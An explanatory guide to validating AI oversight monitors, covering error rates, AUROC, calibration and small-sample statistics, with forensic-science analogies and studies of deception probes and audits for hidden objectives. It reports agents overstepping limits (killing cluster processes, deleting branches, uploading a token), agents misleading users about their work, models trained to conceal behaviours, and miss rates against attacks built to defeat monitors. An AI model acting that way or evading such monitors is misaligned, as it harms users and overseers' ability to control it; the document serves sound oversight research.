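# How to Validate AI Monitoring and Oversight Tools: Benchmarks, Error Rates and Calibration

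## What AI monitors do and how their accuracy is described

An AI monitor is a tool that examines an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states and scores or flags them for a specified problem. The problem may be a user who wants help with a cyberattack, a coding agent that deletes files without being told to, or a chatbot that knowingly gives a false answer. Companies run monitors because their systems produce far more text than any staff could read. Validating a monitor means finding out how often it is right, on what kinds of cases, and with how much certainty. Much of the vocabulary comes from medical screening, where the condition is also rare, the test is also imperfect, and both false alarms and missed cases cause harm.

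### Four monitors

The quickest monitor to build is a second language model that is given written instructions and a transcript to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files on a user's behalf. In its older mode, it asks the user to approve each risky step, while in auto mode another Claude model checks the step instead. That model receives only the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's own prose so that it could not persuade the monitor to approve a step, and they removed the output of the agent's tools because an attacker might have planted instructions there.

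Narrower classifiers, usually trained on labelled examples, handle a single type of request. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced one that labels conversations about nuclear technology as concerning or benign. The agency supplied a list of risk indicators, Anthropic used it to build the classifier, and the two tested the classifier on synthetic prompts (more than 300, according to the government-technology news site FedScoop).

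An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations rather than on text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) while producing an answer. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds almost no cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report accuracy comparable to that of a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

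Deception detectors are grouped by what they look for, and they may use any of these mechanisms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared four. One is a prompted language model that reads the whole transcript, including the suspect model's reasoning before its answer, and grades its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a flag. Another asks the suspect model "did you lie in the last message?" and applies a probe to its activations at the yes or no, where a false "no" might still leave a trace. Lying here means making a false statement while believing it to be false, so a tester has to establish what the model believes before scoring the detector.

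### From score to consequence

In all of these an input arrives, the monitor computes a score, and a score above some threshold, which a person has usually fixed in advance, raises a flag. Kramár and colleagues write the rule for a probe roughly as

flag if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X is the table of activations for the prompt, f is the trained probe, b is a constant that shifts the score, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. A prompted model that answers only yes or no has no visible score, but its instructions do the threshold's job. Auto mode runs in two stages, and Anthropic instructs the quick first stage to "err on the side of blocking", which amounts to a low threshold.

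The effect of an error depends on how the system handles a flag. In auto mode, a first-stage flag sends the same transcript to a slower stage that reasons step by step, and the system blocks the command only if that stage agrees. The agent then receives the refusal and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and turns to a person. A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to just one retry, but it is much more of a burden where every flag goes to a human reviewer.

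The Gemini probes can use two thresholds, passing prompts that score below the lower one, flagging those above the upper one, and sending the rest to a language model to judge. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on a defence against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), describes a similar cascade with a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Anthropic, which built that system, says it adds about 1% to the computation required. Conversations flagged by the nuclear classifier also received a second check, in which software summarised several of them together. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some of those conversations, and the summaries showed that they were harmless.

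In Anthropic's tests, the slower second stage of auto mode cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions let through from 6.6% to 17%. Raising a single threshold also reduces false alarms and increases misses.

### One week of transcripts

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts of coding-agent sessions a week, and 100 of them contain misbehaviour. It flags 90% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones. Every transcript then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it contains misbehaviour and whether the monitor flagged it.

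| | Misbehaviour | No misbehaviour | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

A transcript with misbehaviour is a positive and one without it is a negative. To fill in the table, a tester needs a reference label for each transcript, which is the answer the test treats as true.

The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of positives that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the monitor flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Specificity is the remaining 99%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test set for language-model monitors, scores every monitor on both its miss rate and its false alarm rate, because each miss is a potential harm and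 too many false alarms overwhelm reviewers.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positives, here 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%. A reviewer therefore opens about twelve flagged transcripts for every real case. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positives, here 0.1%. If the TPR and FPR stay the same, precision falls as the base rate falls.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor classifies correctly, is close to useless on this traffic, though it is probably the figure a newcomer would ask for. The monitor in the table classifies 98,991 transcripts correctly, which is 99.0%. A monitor that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%, because its only errors would be the 100 transcripts it should have flagged.

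A monitor that a vendor advertises as "95% accurate" would make 5,000 errors a week on this traffic. The claim would be true if all 5,000 were false alarms and the monitor caught every bad transcript. It would also be true if 4,900 were false alarms and the other 100 were misses, in which case the monitor would catch no bad transcripts.

Accuracy also depends on the share of harmful cases in the test. Anthropic reported that the nuclear classifier detected 94.8% of harmful prompts, had no false positives, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Those figures are consistent only if about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The same classifier would have been 97.4% accurate on an even split of harmful and harmless prompts, and more than 99.99% accurate on traffic with one harmful conversation in a thousand.

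Cooney and colleagues instead report balanced accuracy, the mean of TPR and specificity. A monitor that never flags gets 50% on that measure and the monitor in the table gets 94.5%, which is a more sensible ordering. But balanced accuracy gives the same weight to a percentage point of TPR and a percentage point of FPR, and in this example the first is one transcript and the second is 999. By contrast, when Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, because they wanted the monitor to flag almost no harmless prompts.

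### Detection, ranking and known error rates

When people say that a monitor works, they may mean that it can detect the problem, that it ranks bad cases above good ones, or that its error rates are known. Each claim needs different evidence.

A single success shows that a monitor can detect a problem, but not how often it does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

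AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a monitor's scores rank a set of cases. It is the probability that a random transcript with misbehaviour scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. For example, a monitor might give five transcripts scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the ones at 0.9 and 0.6 contain misbehaviour. Pairing each of those two with each of the three harmless transcripts gives six pairs. The transcript with misbehaviour scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.8, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

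That calculation doesn't use a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the toy monitor catches one of the two bad transcripts and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches both but also flags one of the three harmless ones. The AUROC is 0.83 in both cases. Halving every score also leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but the highest score is then 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 catches nothing.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most misbehaviour when false positives must be rare. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of agents that mislead users about what they have done, and tests a probe meant to detect outright false claims. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs, or 7 out of 37. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. AUROC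 summarises performance over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use, whereas a monitor for rare misbehaviour needs a strict one. The catch rates are also imprecise because they are based on only 37 deceptive runs. In addition, the false positive rate was set per turn (one step by the agent), while catches were counted per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so the share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm could be well above 1%.

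An error rate holds only for the threshold and the kind of cases used to measure it. Auto mode, for example, has had at least four miss rates. Anthropic measured 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what the user wanted, and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Later tests gave 11% on dangerous commands planted in a study, and 7% on attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote to defeat the classifier. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. The 17% comes closest to measuring that rate, but it rests on about nine misses. False positive rates also vary with the cases tested. The Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity.

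The threshold can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues re-ran a deception probe whose developers had reported a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. They found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it the TPR fell to 73.2%. Of the 100 bad transcripts in the running example, the probe would miss about 27 a week, where the published figure implied at most 4. Correcting the threshold doesn't change how the probe ranks transcripts, so nobody could have found this error from the AUROC.

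Some monitors report a probability as well as a flag, and those probabilities need to be validated separately. They are calibrated if, in the stated population, about 80% of cases scored 0.8 are positives, and likewise for other scores. A good ranking doesn't establish calibration, because halving every score, as in the toy example, changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

### Who relies on the figures

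Developers use accuracy figures to decide when people can stop reviewing an AI's actions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its Claude Code plans in August 2026, partly because of the study with planted commands, in which the classifier blocked 89% of the commands and 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. If the classifier blocks a smaller share in real work, more dangerous commands will run in sessions where the user has stopped checking. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

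Developers may also want to base a safety argument on a monitor. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Such a claim would be important in deciding whether to deploy the model, but they conclude that current lie detectors cannot support it.

Outside auditors are often poorly placed to check a monitor's accuracy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved. Goyal and colleagues also simulated auditors who train their own lie detectors with varying access to a model, and scored the detectors by AUROC. AUROC is reasonable for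 comparing levels of access, but an auditor who had to say whether a given reply was a lie would also need a threshold and its error rates.

Regulators and buyers have already encountered this problem with detectors of AI-written text. Workado sold one such detector as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that independent testing on general-purpose content had found 53% accuracy, which is barely better than a coin toss on an even mix of human and machine text. According to the complaint, the underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively, but Workado marketed the product for general use. The company settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

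## What a single verified case can and cannot show

The easiest evidence to collect for a monitor is a single catch, such as when auto mode flagged Claude's commands to tear down running training jobs. A case is verified when someone has established, independently of the monitor's verdict, what the AI system did. This is hard when the question is whether a model meant to deceive. One verified case can answer some questions completely, but it provides almost no information about the monitor's error rates.

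### What one case can settle

A verified catch shows that detection is possible, but a single verified miss is enough to show that the monitor does not catch everything, even after many catches.

A single verified error forced fingerprint examiners to give up their claim of infallibility. In 1984 an FBI manual described fingerprinting as "infallible". Twenty years later an FBI examiner wrongly concluded with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Portland, Oregon. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers (PCAST), recounts the case and explains how the error happened. The examiner first marked seven points on the Madrid print, then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's print better. The FBI Laboratory responded by requiring, in certain cases, a second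 examiner who does not know the first one's conclusion. The case revealed one way examiners can go wrong, but it could not show whether they do so once in a hundred comparisons or once in a million.

A single case is also enough to find a bug, because software errors recur. Suppose the monitor in the running example misses a transcript because the program cuts off every transcript at a fixed length, and the misbehaviour came after the cut. Engineers can infer from this one miss that the monitor receives nothing past that point. They would still have to count transcripts to learn how many of the 100 bad ones a week the bug affects.

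### The arithmetic of one hit

Suppose someone picks one transcript at random from those that contain misbehaviour, and the monitor flags it. The observed TPR is one out of one, or 100%. An exact 95% confidence interval gives the range of true TPRs reasonably compatible with that result. Its lower end is the TPR at which a result this good would occur only 2.5% of the time. With one trial, the chance of a hit is the TPR itself, so the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. In the running example, the monitor might be catching anywhere from two or three of the 100 bad transcripts a week to all of them.

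The chance of n hits in n independent trials is the TPR raised to the power n, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.025^(1/n). Ten hits out of ten give an interval of about 69% to 100%, which still allows for 31 misses a week. Raising the lower end to 95% takes 72 hits without a miss.

The same evidence can be used to compare two candidate monitors, one with a TPR of 90% and one with a TPR of 50%. The first is 1.8 times as likely to flag the transcript (0.9/0.5), so after a hit, someone who had thought the two equally likely should put 64% on the better one. Ten hits in ten independent cases favour it by about 357 to 1, but they favour a TPR of 90% over one of 80% by only 3.2 to 1. A handful of cases can therefore be enough to rule out a poor monitor, but distinguishing a good one from a fairly good one takes many more.

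In the first of these comparisons, a miss is stronger evidence than a hit. The better monitor misses with probability 0.1 and the worse one with probability 0.5, so a miss is five times as likely to occur with the worse monitor. Even so, after one miss in one trial, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 0% to 97.5%.

None of these calculations involves a harmless transcript. A monitor that flags everything is certain to score the hit, so the hit favours it over the monitor with a TPR of 90%, by a likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1, even though it would send reviewers all 100,000 transcripts every week.

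Small samples of negatives leave the false positive rate (FPR) just as uncertain. PCAST cites a pilot study in which six fingerprint examiners reached a conclusion on 15 pairs of prints from different people and declared one false match. The researcher excluded it as an apparent clerical error. Even with no errors in the remaining 14 pairs, the upper 95% bound on the FPR was 19%.

### How the case was chosen

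An interval of 2.5% to 100% is wide, and it is valid only if nobody chose the transcript because of the result. Published catches rarely meet that condition. A monitor with a TPR of 10% has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 incidents. If its developer then writes up one catch and leaves out the misses, readers see one success in one attempt.

Replaying a known incident after adjusting the monitor to catch it provides no evidence about other transcripts. For example, if a monitor missed a transcript that scored 0.62 because the threshold was 0.7, and engineers lower the threshold to 0.6, the second run is certain to flag it. The replay does make a good regression test, which is a check that a fault stays fixed after later changes. But the lower threshold will also flag more harmless transcripts, and the replay can't show how many. Catching ten rewritten versions of the incident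 adds little evidence, because they share whatever made the original detectable and are therefore closer to one trial than to ten.

Explanations can mislead in the same way as catches. There is a well-documented example in interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early language model that summarises each sentence as 768 numbers, one per neuron in its final layer. They used the common method of running a large collection of sentences through the model and reading those that give a chosen neuron its highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, which suggests that the neuron represents song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical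 events. Those from a collection of novels described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

To test the method systematically, the researchers then had annotators read sets of ten sentences and look for a shared pattern, without knowing whether the ten were top sentences or a random draw. Some sets of top sentences belonged to neurons, and others to random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers. Two annotators judged each set, and the table gives the number of sets in which both found a pattern.

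| Ten sentences taken from | Sets with a pattern | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Top of a neuron | 20 of 25 | 80% | 59% to 93% |
| Top of a random direction | 27 of 33 | 82% | 65% to 93% |
| Random draw | 4 of 29 | 14% | 4% to 32% |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the original paper gives no confidence intervals; those in the table are calculated from its counts. They clearly show that top sentences share patterns more often than random ones, but they give no evidence that neurons do better than arbitrary directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the model placing similar sentences close together, so that the extreme sentences in almost any direction resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, which is why the apparent meaning changed from Quora to Wikipedia. People's readiness to see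 patterns contributed too. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random draws.

The simplest activation probes score text along a single direction in a model's activations. If the ten transcripts that score highest on such a probe all look deceptive, that is weak evidence for the probe unless scoring the same set of transcripts along a random direction gives a less convincing top ten.

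A similar problem arose in image recognition, where Adebayo and colleagues (2018) examined a popular class of methods for highlighting the pixels behind a model's decision. According to the summary in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the methods were not sensitive to whether the model had been trained. A highlighted picture could therefore look right without reflecting anything the model had learned. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blame illusory progress in interpretability on an over-reliance on intuition and individual examples. They want researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses that a test could prove wrong.

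### One audited model against 56

In an audit of a whole AI system, the single case is a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective (seeking high scores in training by unintended means) and to conceal it. Four teams who had not been told the objective investigated the model with auditing tools, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

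That result showed that people can uncover a concealed objective. Three successes among four teams give a wide interval for the success rate of such teams, 19% to 99%, but the larger limitation is that all four examined the same model with the same hidden objective. The experiment therefore could not show how success varies from one objective to another. The same people also could not repeat the audit once they knew the answer. Bricken and colleagues (2025) made the audit repeatable by replacing the teams with AI agents, but still used only that one model.

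AuditBench varies the model being investigated. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation, in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model with one added tool or none, then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any guess captured the implanted behaviour. Each of the 13 tool configurations was run 16 times on every model, for 896 runs per configuration.

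With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as raw text.

Testing on a single model would have given a misleading picture of several tools. One was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that people can try to name. On one of the models that were sceptical about AI regulation, it raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The features related to AI governance, so the agent asked about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. This case convincingly demonstrates how the tool can help, but across the benchmark the tool gave little benefit on any type of model. The model was also one of 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools, which made it a favourable test case.

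A test on a single behaviour could have made Petri, a tool that supplies transcripts of automated conversations with the model, look excellent or harmful. On models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, Petri raised the agent's successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. On models that withhold information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Over all 56 models, the agent's success rate with Petri was 30.9%, slightly lower than with chat alone. The agent tended to pursue suspicions raised in Petri's summaries and asked fewer questions of its own.

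The way a model had been trained mattered about as much as the tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and then only lightly trained not to confess, and 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 2025 audit had inspired the use of documents, which produced the easier targets. That is a reason not to assume that three teams in four would succeed elsewhere, though the success rates of human investigators and Claude Haiku 4.5 are not directly comparable.

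AuditBench also has gaps. All 56 models have an implanted behaviour, so the success rates are true positive rates with no matching false positive rate. An agent that must submit ten guesses would accuse even a harmless model of something. False positives are a practical worry because one tool, which steered models towards honesty, often produced false confessions of misalignment. The main results also come from a single base model, and the 896 runs per tool cover only 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own.

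### Experience without answers

Even thousands of past cases can't establish a method's error rate if mistakes can go unnoticed. Fingerprint examiners relied on such experience in American courts, where a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to "an error rate of one per every 11 million cases" because the FBI knew of only one mistake. PCAST called this a fallacy, since examiners rarely learn the correct answer in real casework and an undiscovered false match is recorded as a success. The council also held that training, professional standards and agreement among experts could not replace testing examiners on problems with known answers and counting their errors.

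The usual test is a black-box study, which measures the accuracy of examiners' conclusions without considering how they reached them, according to NIJ, the research agency of the US Justice Department. FBI scientists and collaborators published one in 2011. They assembled 744 pairs of prints, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers, and gave 100 pairs to each of 169 examiners. To make the different-finger pairs realistically hard, they searched a database of 58 million fingerprints and chose from the closest wrong matches. Examiners declared a false match in 6 of 3,628 comparisons, or 1 in 604, with an upper bound of 1 in 306. The lower of those rates is about 18,000 times the rate given in the testimony.

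A Miami-Dade police study found far more errors, 42 in 995, though 35 of those may have been clerical. PCAST wanted jurors to hear the results of both studies. It accepted fingerprint comparison as valid on this evidence and rejected bitemark analysis, which no proper study supported.

Practitioners raised several objections, which PCAST (2017) answered in an addendum. The Justice Department had complained that the council overlooked many published studies, but had none to add when asked for them. An official committee on hair and other materials conceded that hair comparison had no known error rate but denied that this made the discipline less scientific. The council disagreed because it considered the missing error rate to be the problem.

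The developer of one program for analysing mixed DNA argued that his software needed no such testing, because its mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. The council replied that the mathematics depends on assumptions about DNA profiles, and that those need testing. In a murder case in New York, his program and a competitor's had given conflicting results on whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA. One sample cannot show which program errs more often, but the conflict makes it hard to accept that testing is unnecessary.

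A better objection came from a committee of fingerprint specialists, who supported black-box studies but feared that focusing only on them would take money from research into how examiners decide. That research could make the method more objective. PCAST agreed for methods with known error rates but not for untested ones. The specialists also compared themselves to doctors, who often treat patients based on experience alone. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, whereas the law requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods.

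Kaminar, writing in a journal for Texas prosecutors, accused the council of inventing the concept of "foundational validity" and of setting its own thresholds for what courts may admit, while claiming to leave admissibility to judges. This objection is about who decides how much error is acceptable, and doesn't provide another way to measure the error.

Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) make the opposite criticism in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*. They think the council accepted fingerprint comparison on too little evidence, since it relied on two black-box studies and only one more had appeared by the time they wrote. They add that examiners follow no standard method, so an average error rate combines the results of different personal strategies and cannot be attributed to any one procedure. Developers of AI monitors can avoid this problem by keeping the model, instructions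 and threshold constant and reporting the measured rates for that version.

The council's standard applied to evidence in court, and the council allowed that police investigations can also draw on exploratory methods. A monitor that only suggests which transcripts a person should read first is closer to an investigative lead, because the reader checks each flag. A monitor that lets a command run whenever it raises no flag is more like court testimony, because no one checks after it. Untested experience is a much poorer basis for the second use than for the first.

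### When there are only a few cases

Case evidence is easiest to defend when failures are both rare and severe. If AI agents have seriously sabotaged a company's systems only three times, nobody can collect 72 real positives. This limits measurement of the TPR, but a developer can still measure the FPR because harmless transcripts are plentiful, at 99,900 a week in the running example. Developers can also implant the failure in test models, as AuditBench does, and use the few real incidents to judge whether the artificial ones are realistic.

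How much a series of real cases can show depends on how the company collected them. Suppose the company records every incident it learns of in a year, by whatever means. If there are three and the monitor flagged them all, the lower end of the interval for its TPR is 29%, assuming the incidents are independent and typical of later ones. That is still evidence, though weak. But if the company learns of incidents only when the monitor flags them, the monitor will have caught every incident on record whatever its true TPR. The figure of one error in 11 million cases rests on the same mistake, because the FBI counted only the errors it knew about.

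Checking cases that the monitor has already flagged can yield a useful rate. In a 2002 study, the FBI used DNA to recheck hairs that its examiners had found indistinguishable under the microscope in real cases. In 11% of these matches, the hairs came from different people. PCAST called this a "stunningly high error rate in practice". More precisely, it is the share of declared matches that were wrong, or one minus precision. Calculating the false positive rate would require a count of all comparisons between different people's hair, including those the examiners got right. The 11% also doesn't account for true matches that the examiners missed. If a company reviews every transcript its monitor flags for a week and finds that 90 of 1,089 flags were right, it has likewise measured the monitor's precision.

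A small series can also help to establish a cause. After the FBI's Mayfield error, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in real casework five years earlier. They led the examiners to believe that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched. Four of the five no longer declared a match. The interval for that proportion ran from 28% to over 99%, so the experiment could not show how often such information sways an examiner. PCAST considered this line of work too small for precise estimates but credited the researchers with drawing attention to the bias. In larger studies, FBI scientists later found that examiners' conclusions influence the features they mark on a print, when the features are supposed to determine the conclusions.

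A verified case is useful as evidence only if other people can rerun and question it. They need the full transcript, the monitor's version, score and threshold, and an account of how the incident was discovered. They also need to know whether engineers had already tuned the monitor on the incident, and how many others the developer looked at before choosing it. Without that number, they can't tell whether the monitor caught the only incident it was tried on or just one of twenty.

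## Stating the claim before testing it

An error rate requires a test on many labelled cases, and it answers only one question about a monitor. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports two very different success rates for the same monitor, a language model that read conversations message by message, looking for users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. When false alarms were limited to at most 10% of harmless conversations, the monitor flagged 95.6% of the harmful ones at some point. It succeeded in only 16.6% of cases when success required the first flag to fall between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that carried out the final goal.

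Almost all of the shortfall across the tested monitors came from flagging too early, often on preparatory steps. Whether an early flag is an error depends on what the monitor is for. An early flag does no harm if a company is collecting suspicious conversations to read later, but it may be a nuisance if each flag halts an agent in the middle of a job.

The standard approach in educational testing goes back to the theorists Messick and Kane, who treat validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use of a score, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's version to machine learning. The first step in that approach is to state exactly what someone intends to conclude from a benchmark score. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes that evidence for one use does not validate another.

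### Eight parts of a claim

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) turns this idea into an eight-field specification for activation probes. The fields suit other monitors with little change. The table shows each field's entry for the running example and an alternative.

| Field | Running example | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The agent took a damaging action that the user had not asked for | The agent misled the user about its work |
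| Information visible | The user's messages, the agent's commands and their output | The messages and commands only |
| Identity of cases | All sessions on one coding task go into the same data set, for tuning or for testing | Sessions on one task may go into both |
| Timing | After the session ends | Before each command runs |
| Operational unit | One transcript | One command |
| Comparator | A cheap word-based classifier that reads the same text | A monitor that never flags |
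| Calibration | A threshold that flags 1% of harmless transcripts from earlier weeks | The same rule applied to synthetic transcripts |
| Cost | 1,089 reviews a week, at ten minutes each | One interrupted session per false alarm |

"Calibration" in Gao's list means choosing the threshold on separate cases, not checking probability scores.

Changing what a monitor is meant to detect can turn a correct flag into a false alarm. Anthropic's internal log of agents that overstepped includes one that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and one that uploaded an engineer's authentication token to a computing cluster. An agent can do either openly, so a monitor for deception could correctly leave both unflagged. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on copies of harmful conversations, edited so that the agent refuses at the moment when it would first have done harm. A flag on such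 a copy is correct if the monitor is meant to detect harmful requests, but a false alarm if it is meant to detect harmful actions, as in their benchmark. Even monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the copies on most of the models tested.

Timing determines what information a monitor has and what it can prevent. Auto mode checks each command before it runs, whereas OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, according to IT Brief Australia. A monitor that reviews a finished session can use the results of every command, which should make problems easier to detect, but by then the agent may already have deleted files. Because of these differences, an error rate measured in one setting is weak evidence of the error rate in the other.

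The identity field stops a monitor from getting credit for recognising cases it has seen before. If sessions on one task appear in both the tuning data and the test data, the test measures how well the monitor handles new attempts at familiar tasks. A company that expects new tasks every week needs a harder test, using tasks that are absent from the tuning data. Similarly, a threshold set on synthetic transcripts may flag far more or far less than 1% of real ones. For each such change, Gao requires either new evidence or an explicit assumption that the old result carries over.

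The cost field is the easiest to leave blank. At ten minutes a review, the monitor in the running example takes about 180 hours of reviewers' time a week, which probably matters more than the computing bill. Gao measured the computing cost of reading out activations and recorded the cost of human review as unmeasured, which is better than letting readers assume it is small.

The scheme is one author's proposal, and Gao does not claim that any part of it is new. Other researchers use different criteria; Pramod and colleagues, for instance, define a monitor by what it observes, when it runs and how it scores. Gao's audit found no monitor that met the full standard, so it shows that the scheme can reject a claim, but not that monitors that pass will do well in use.

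### False alarms over many steps

The operational unit is the item for which one alarm triggers one review. Monitors often score single steps while people review whole sessions, so a false positive rate (FPR) for steps can look deceptively low.

Suppose a monitor has an FPR of 5% on each step of a harmless session of n steps, and false alarms on different steps are independent. Each step passes without a flag with probability 0.95, so all n steps pass with probability 0.95^n. The chance of at least one false alarm in the session is therefore 1 − 0.95^n.

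| Steps in the session | If steps are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5% | 100% |

Real steps are rarely independent. A project with an alarming folder name might set off the monitor at every step, concentrating the false alarms in a few sessions. Without assumptions about dependence, a step-level FPR of p guarantees only that the rate for n-step sessions lies between p and the smaller of np and 1. The rate is p if a false alarm on one step always comes with false alarms on all the others, and np if no session has more than one false alarm.

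The step-level rate may also change during a session. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calibrates a single threshold for all steps but notes that scores may depend systematically on the step number. If the rate does change, the session-level rate lies between the highest rate at any step and the sum of the rates across all steps.

In the running example, a developer who mistook a 5% FPR per step for a rate per transcript would plan for 4,995 false alarms a week. If every transcript had 20 independent steps, the monitor would instead flag about 64,000 harmless transcripts. To guarantee that it flagged no more than 1% of harmless transcripts, whether or not the steps were independent, it would need an FPR of 0.05% per step, or one step in 2,000. The deception probe from *AgentDecept* has an FPR of 1% per turn. Its chance of raising at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 16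 turns is 14.9% if the turns are independent and could be anywhere from 1% to 16% if they are not.

Testing more steps doesn't narrow these bounds. The tester has to group the steps by session and count the sessions with at least one flag. Catches also have to be counted by session. If a bad transcript contains three damaging steps and the monitor independently catches each with probability 50%, it flags the transcript 87.5% of the time.

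Auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% is per action. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team reports that auto mode blocked something in roughly 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would cause a block in about 10% of harmless sessions if each had about 26 independent actions. Some or all of the team's blocks may have been correct, but the 10% figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

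A monitor can have more than one operational unit. In auto mode, the action is the right unit for counting the agent's retries, but the burden on people depends on how many sessions have enough blocks to bring in a person.

### Three levels of claim

Stronger claims need more evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) and other recent work on validity share this premise. Gao distinguishes three levels for activation probes.

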